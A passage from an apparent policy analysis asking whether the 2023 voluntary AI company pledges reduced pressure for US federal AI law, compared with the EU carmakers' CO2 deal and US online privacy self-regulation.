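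Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effects when a whole industry took part, so the July 2023 deal would have become less reassuring as developers outside it, such as xAI, caught up. Any reassurance also has to last until legislators vote, which may take years, whereas a survey records how people react soon after reading about a programme. Any reassurance in Britain had limits, since most of the public still wanted the AI Security Institute to have statutory powers almost two years after the Bletchley agreement.

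### Two older deals with different endings

Carmakers in Europe made a deal that a binding rule later replaced. In 1998 their association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that by 2008 its members' new cars would emit on average no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, down from about 185 in the mid-1990s. The Commission said it would propose a law if they missed the target. Progress was too slow, and the Commission announced in 2007 that it would legislate. New cars sold in the EU still averaged about 154 grams in 2008. A 2009 regulation set a limit of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, with fines for companies that exceeded it.

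The deal was a slow bridge to regulation, which came eleven years after the promise, and the EU had originally aimed for 120 grams. But the deal made the regulation easier to justify because it set a numerical target and a deadline. Officials could measure every manufacturer's cars, and nobody had to argue about whether the industry was making a reasonable effort.

In the late 1990s, by contrast, US internet companies promised to publish privacy policies and follow industry codes, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cited self-regulation as a reason to hold off on a law. It told Congress in 1999 that online privacy legislation was not appropriate at that time because the agency wanted to give self-regulation a chance. Evidence of a federal agency explicitly making such an argument to Congress is missing for the 2023 AI pledges.

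A year later the FTC changed its mind. Its survey had found that only about a fifth of websites even partly followed all four of its basic privacy principles, and a majority of commissioners asked Congress for a law. Congress didn't pass one, and in 2001 a new FTC chairman decided to concentrate on enforcing existing law. The United States still has no general federal privacy law, although California and many other states have passed their own. Self-regulation may have made supporters of a federal law miss their best opportunity, but it can't fully explain why they failed after the FTC stopped defending self-regulation.

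The European Commission had a measurable target and could propose a law itself, and it kept the same position for a decade. The FTC had vaguer promises to assess and could only ask Congress to act, and its policy changed with its leadership. The White House deal resembles the FTC's privacy case. It set no measurable standard, the president who arranged it depended on Congress for a statute, and his successor wanted a different policy. Later state laws on frontier AI also follow the pattern of state privacy laws.

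### The missing comparison

Testing whether the 2023 pledges weakened the demand for a federal law would require comparing the United States with an otherwise identical country that made no deal, and none exists. Canada and Britain had deals of their own, and the EU had introduced its bill before any of these deals. Comparing American states doesn't help either, because the companies' promises applied to the whole country. Comparing demand before and after the July announcement wouldn't isolate the pledges' effect, because the next 18 months also brought Biden's executive order, a presidential election and the order's revocation.

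Researchers could still answer part of the question by describing the AI pledges to a random half of a group of voters or legislative staff, then asking everyone whether they support a law on testing. This would measure the pledges' effect on opinion, but not on whether a bill passes. Records of what lobbyists told members of Congress in private would be more useful, but companies have little reason to release them.

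The effect of the pledges depends largely on how likely Congress was to pass a law when the companies signed. In the numerical example, if that chance was 0.15, the pledges made no difference, because nobody would have found a campaign worthwhile. If it was 0.3, a believable pledge could have been decisive. Nobody measured the chance in 2023, and the absence of a federal law since then doesn't reveal it, because there could have been no law in either case.
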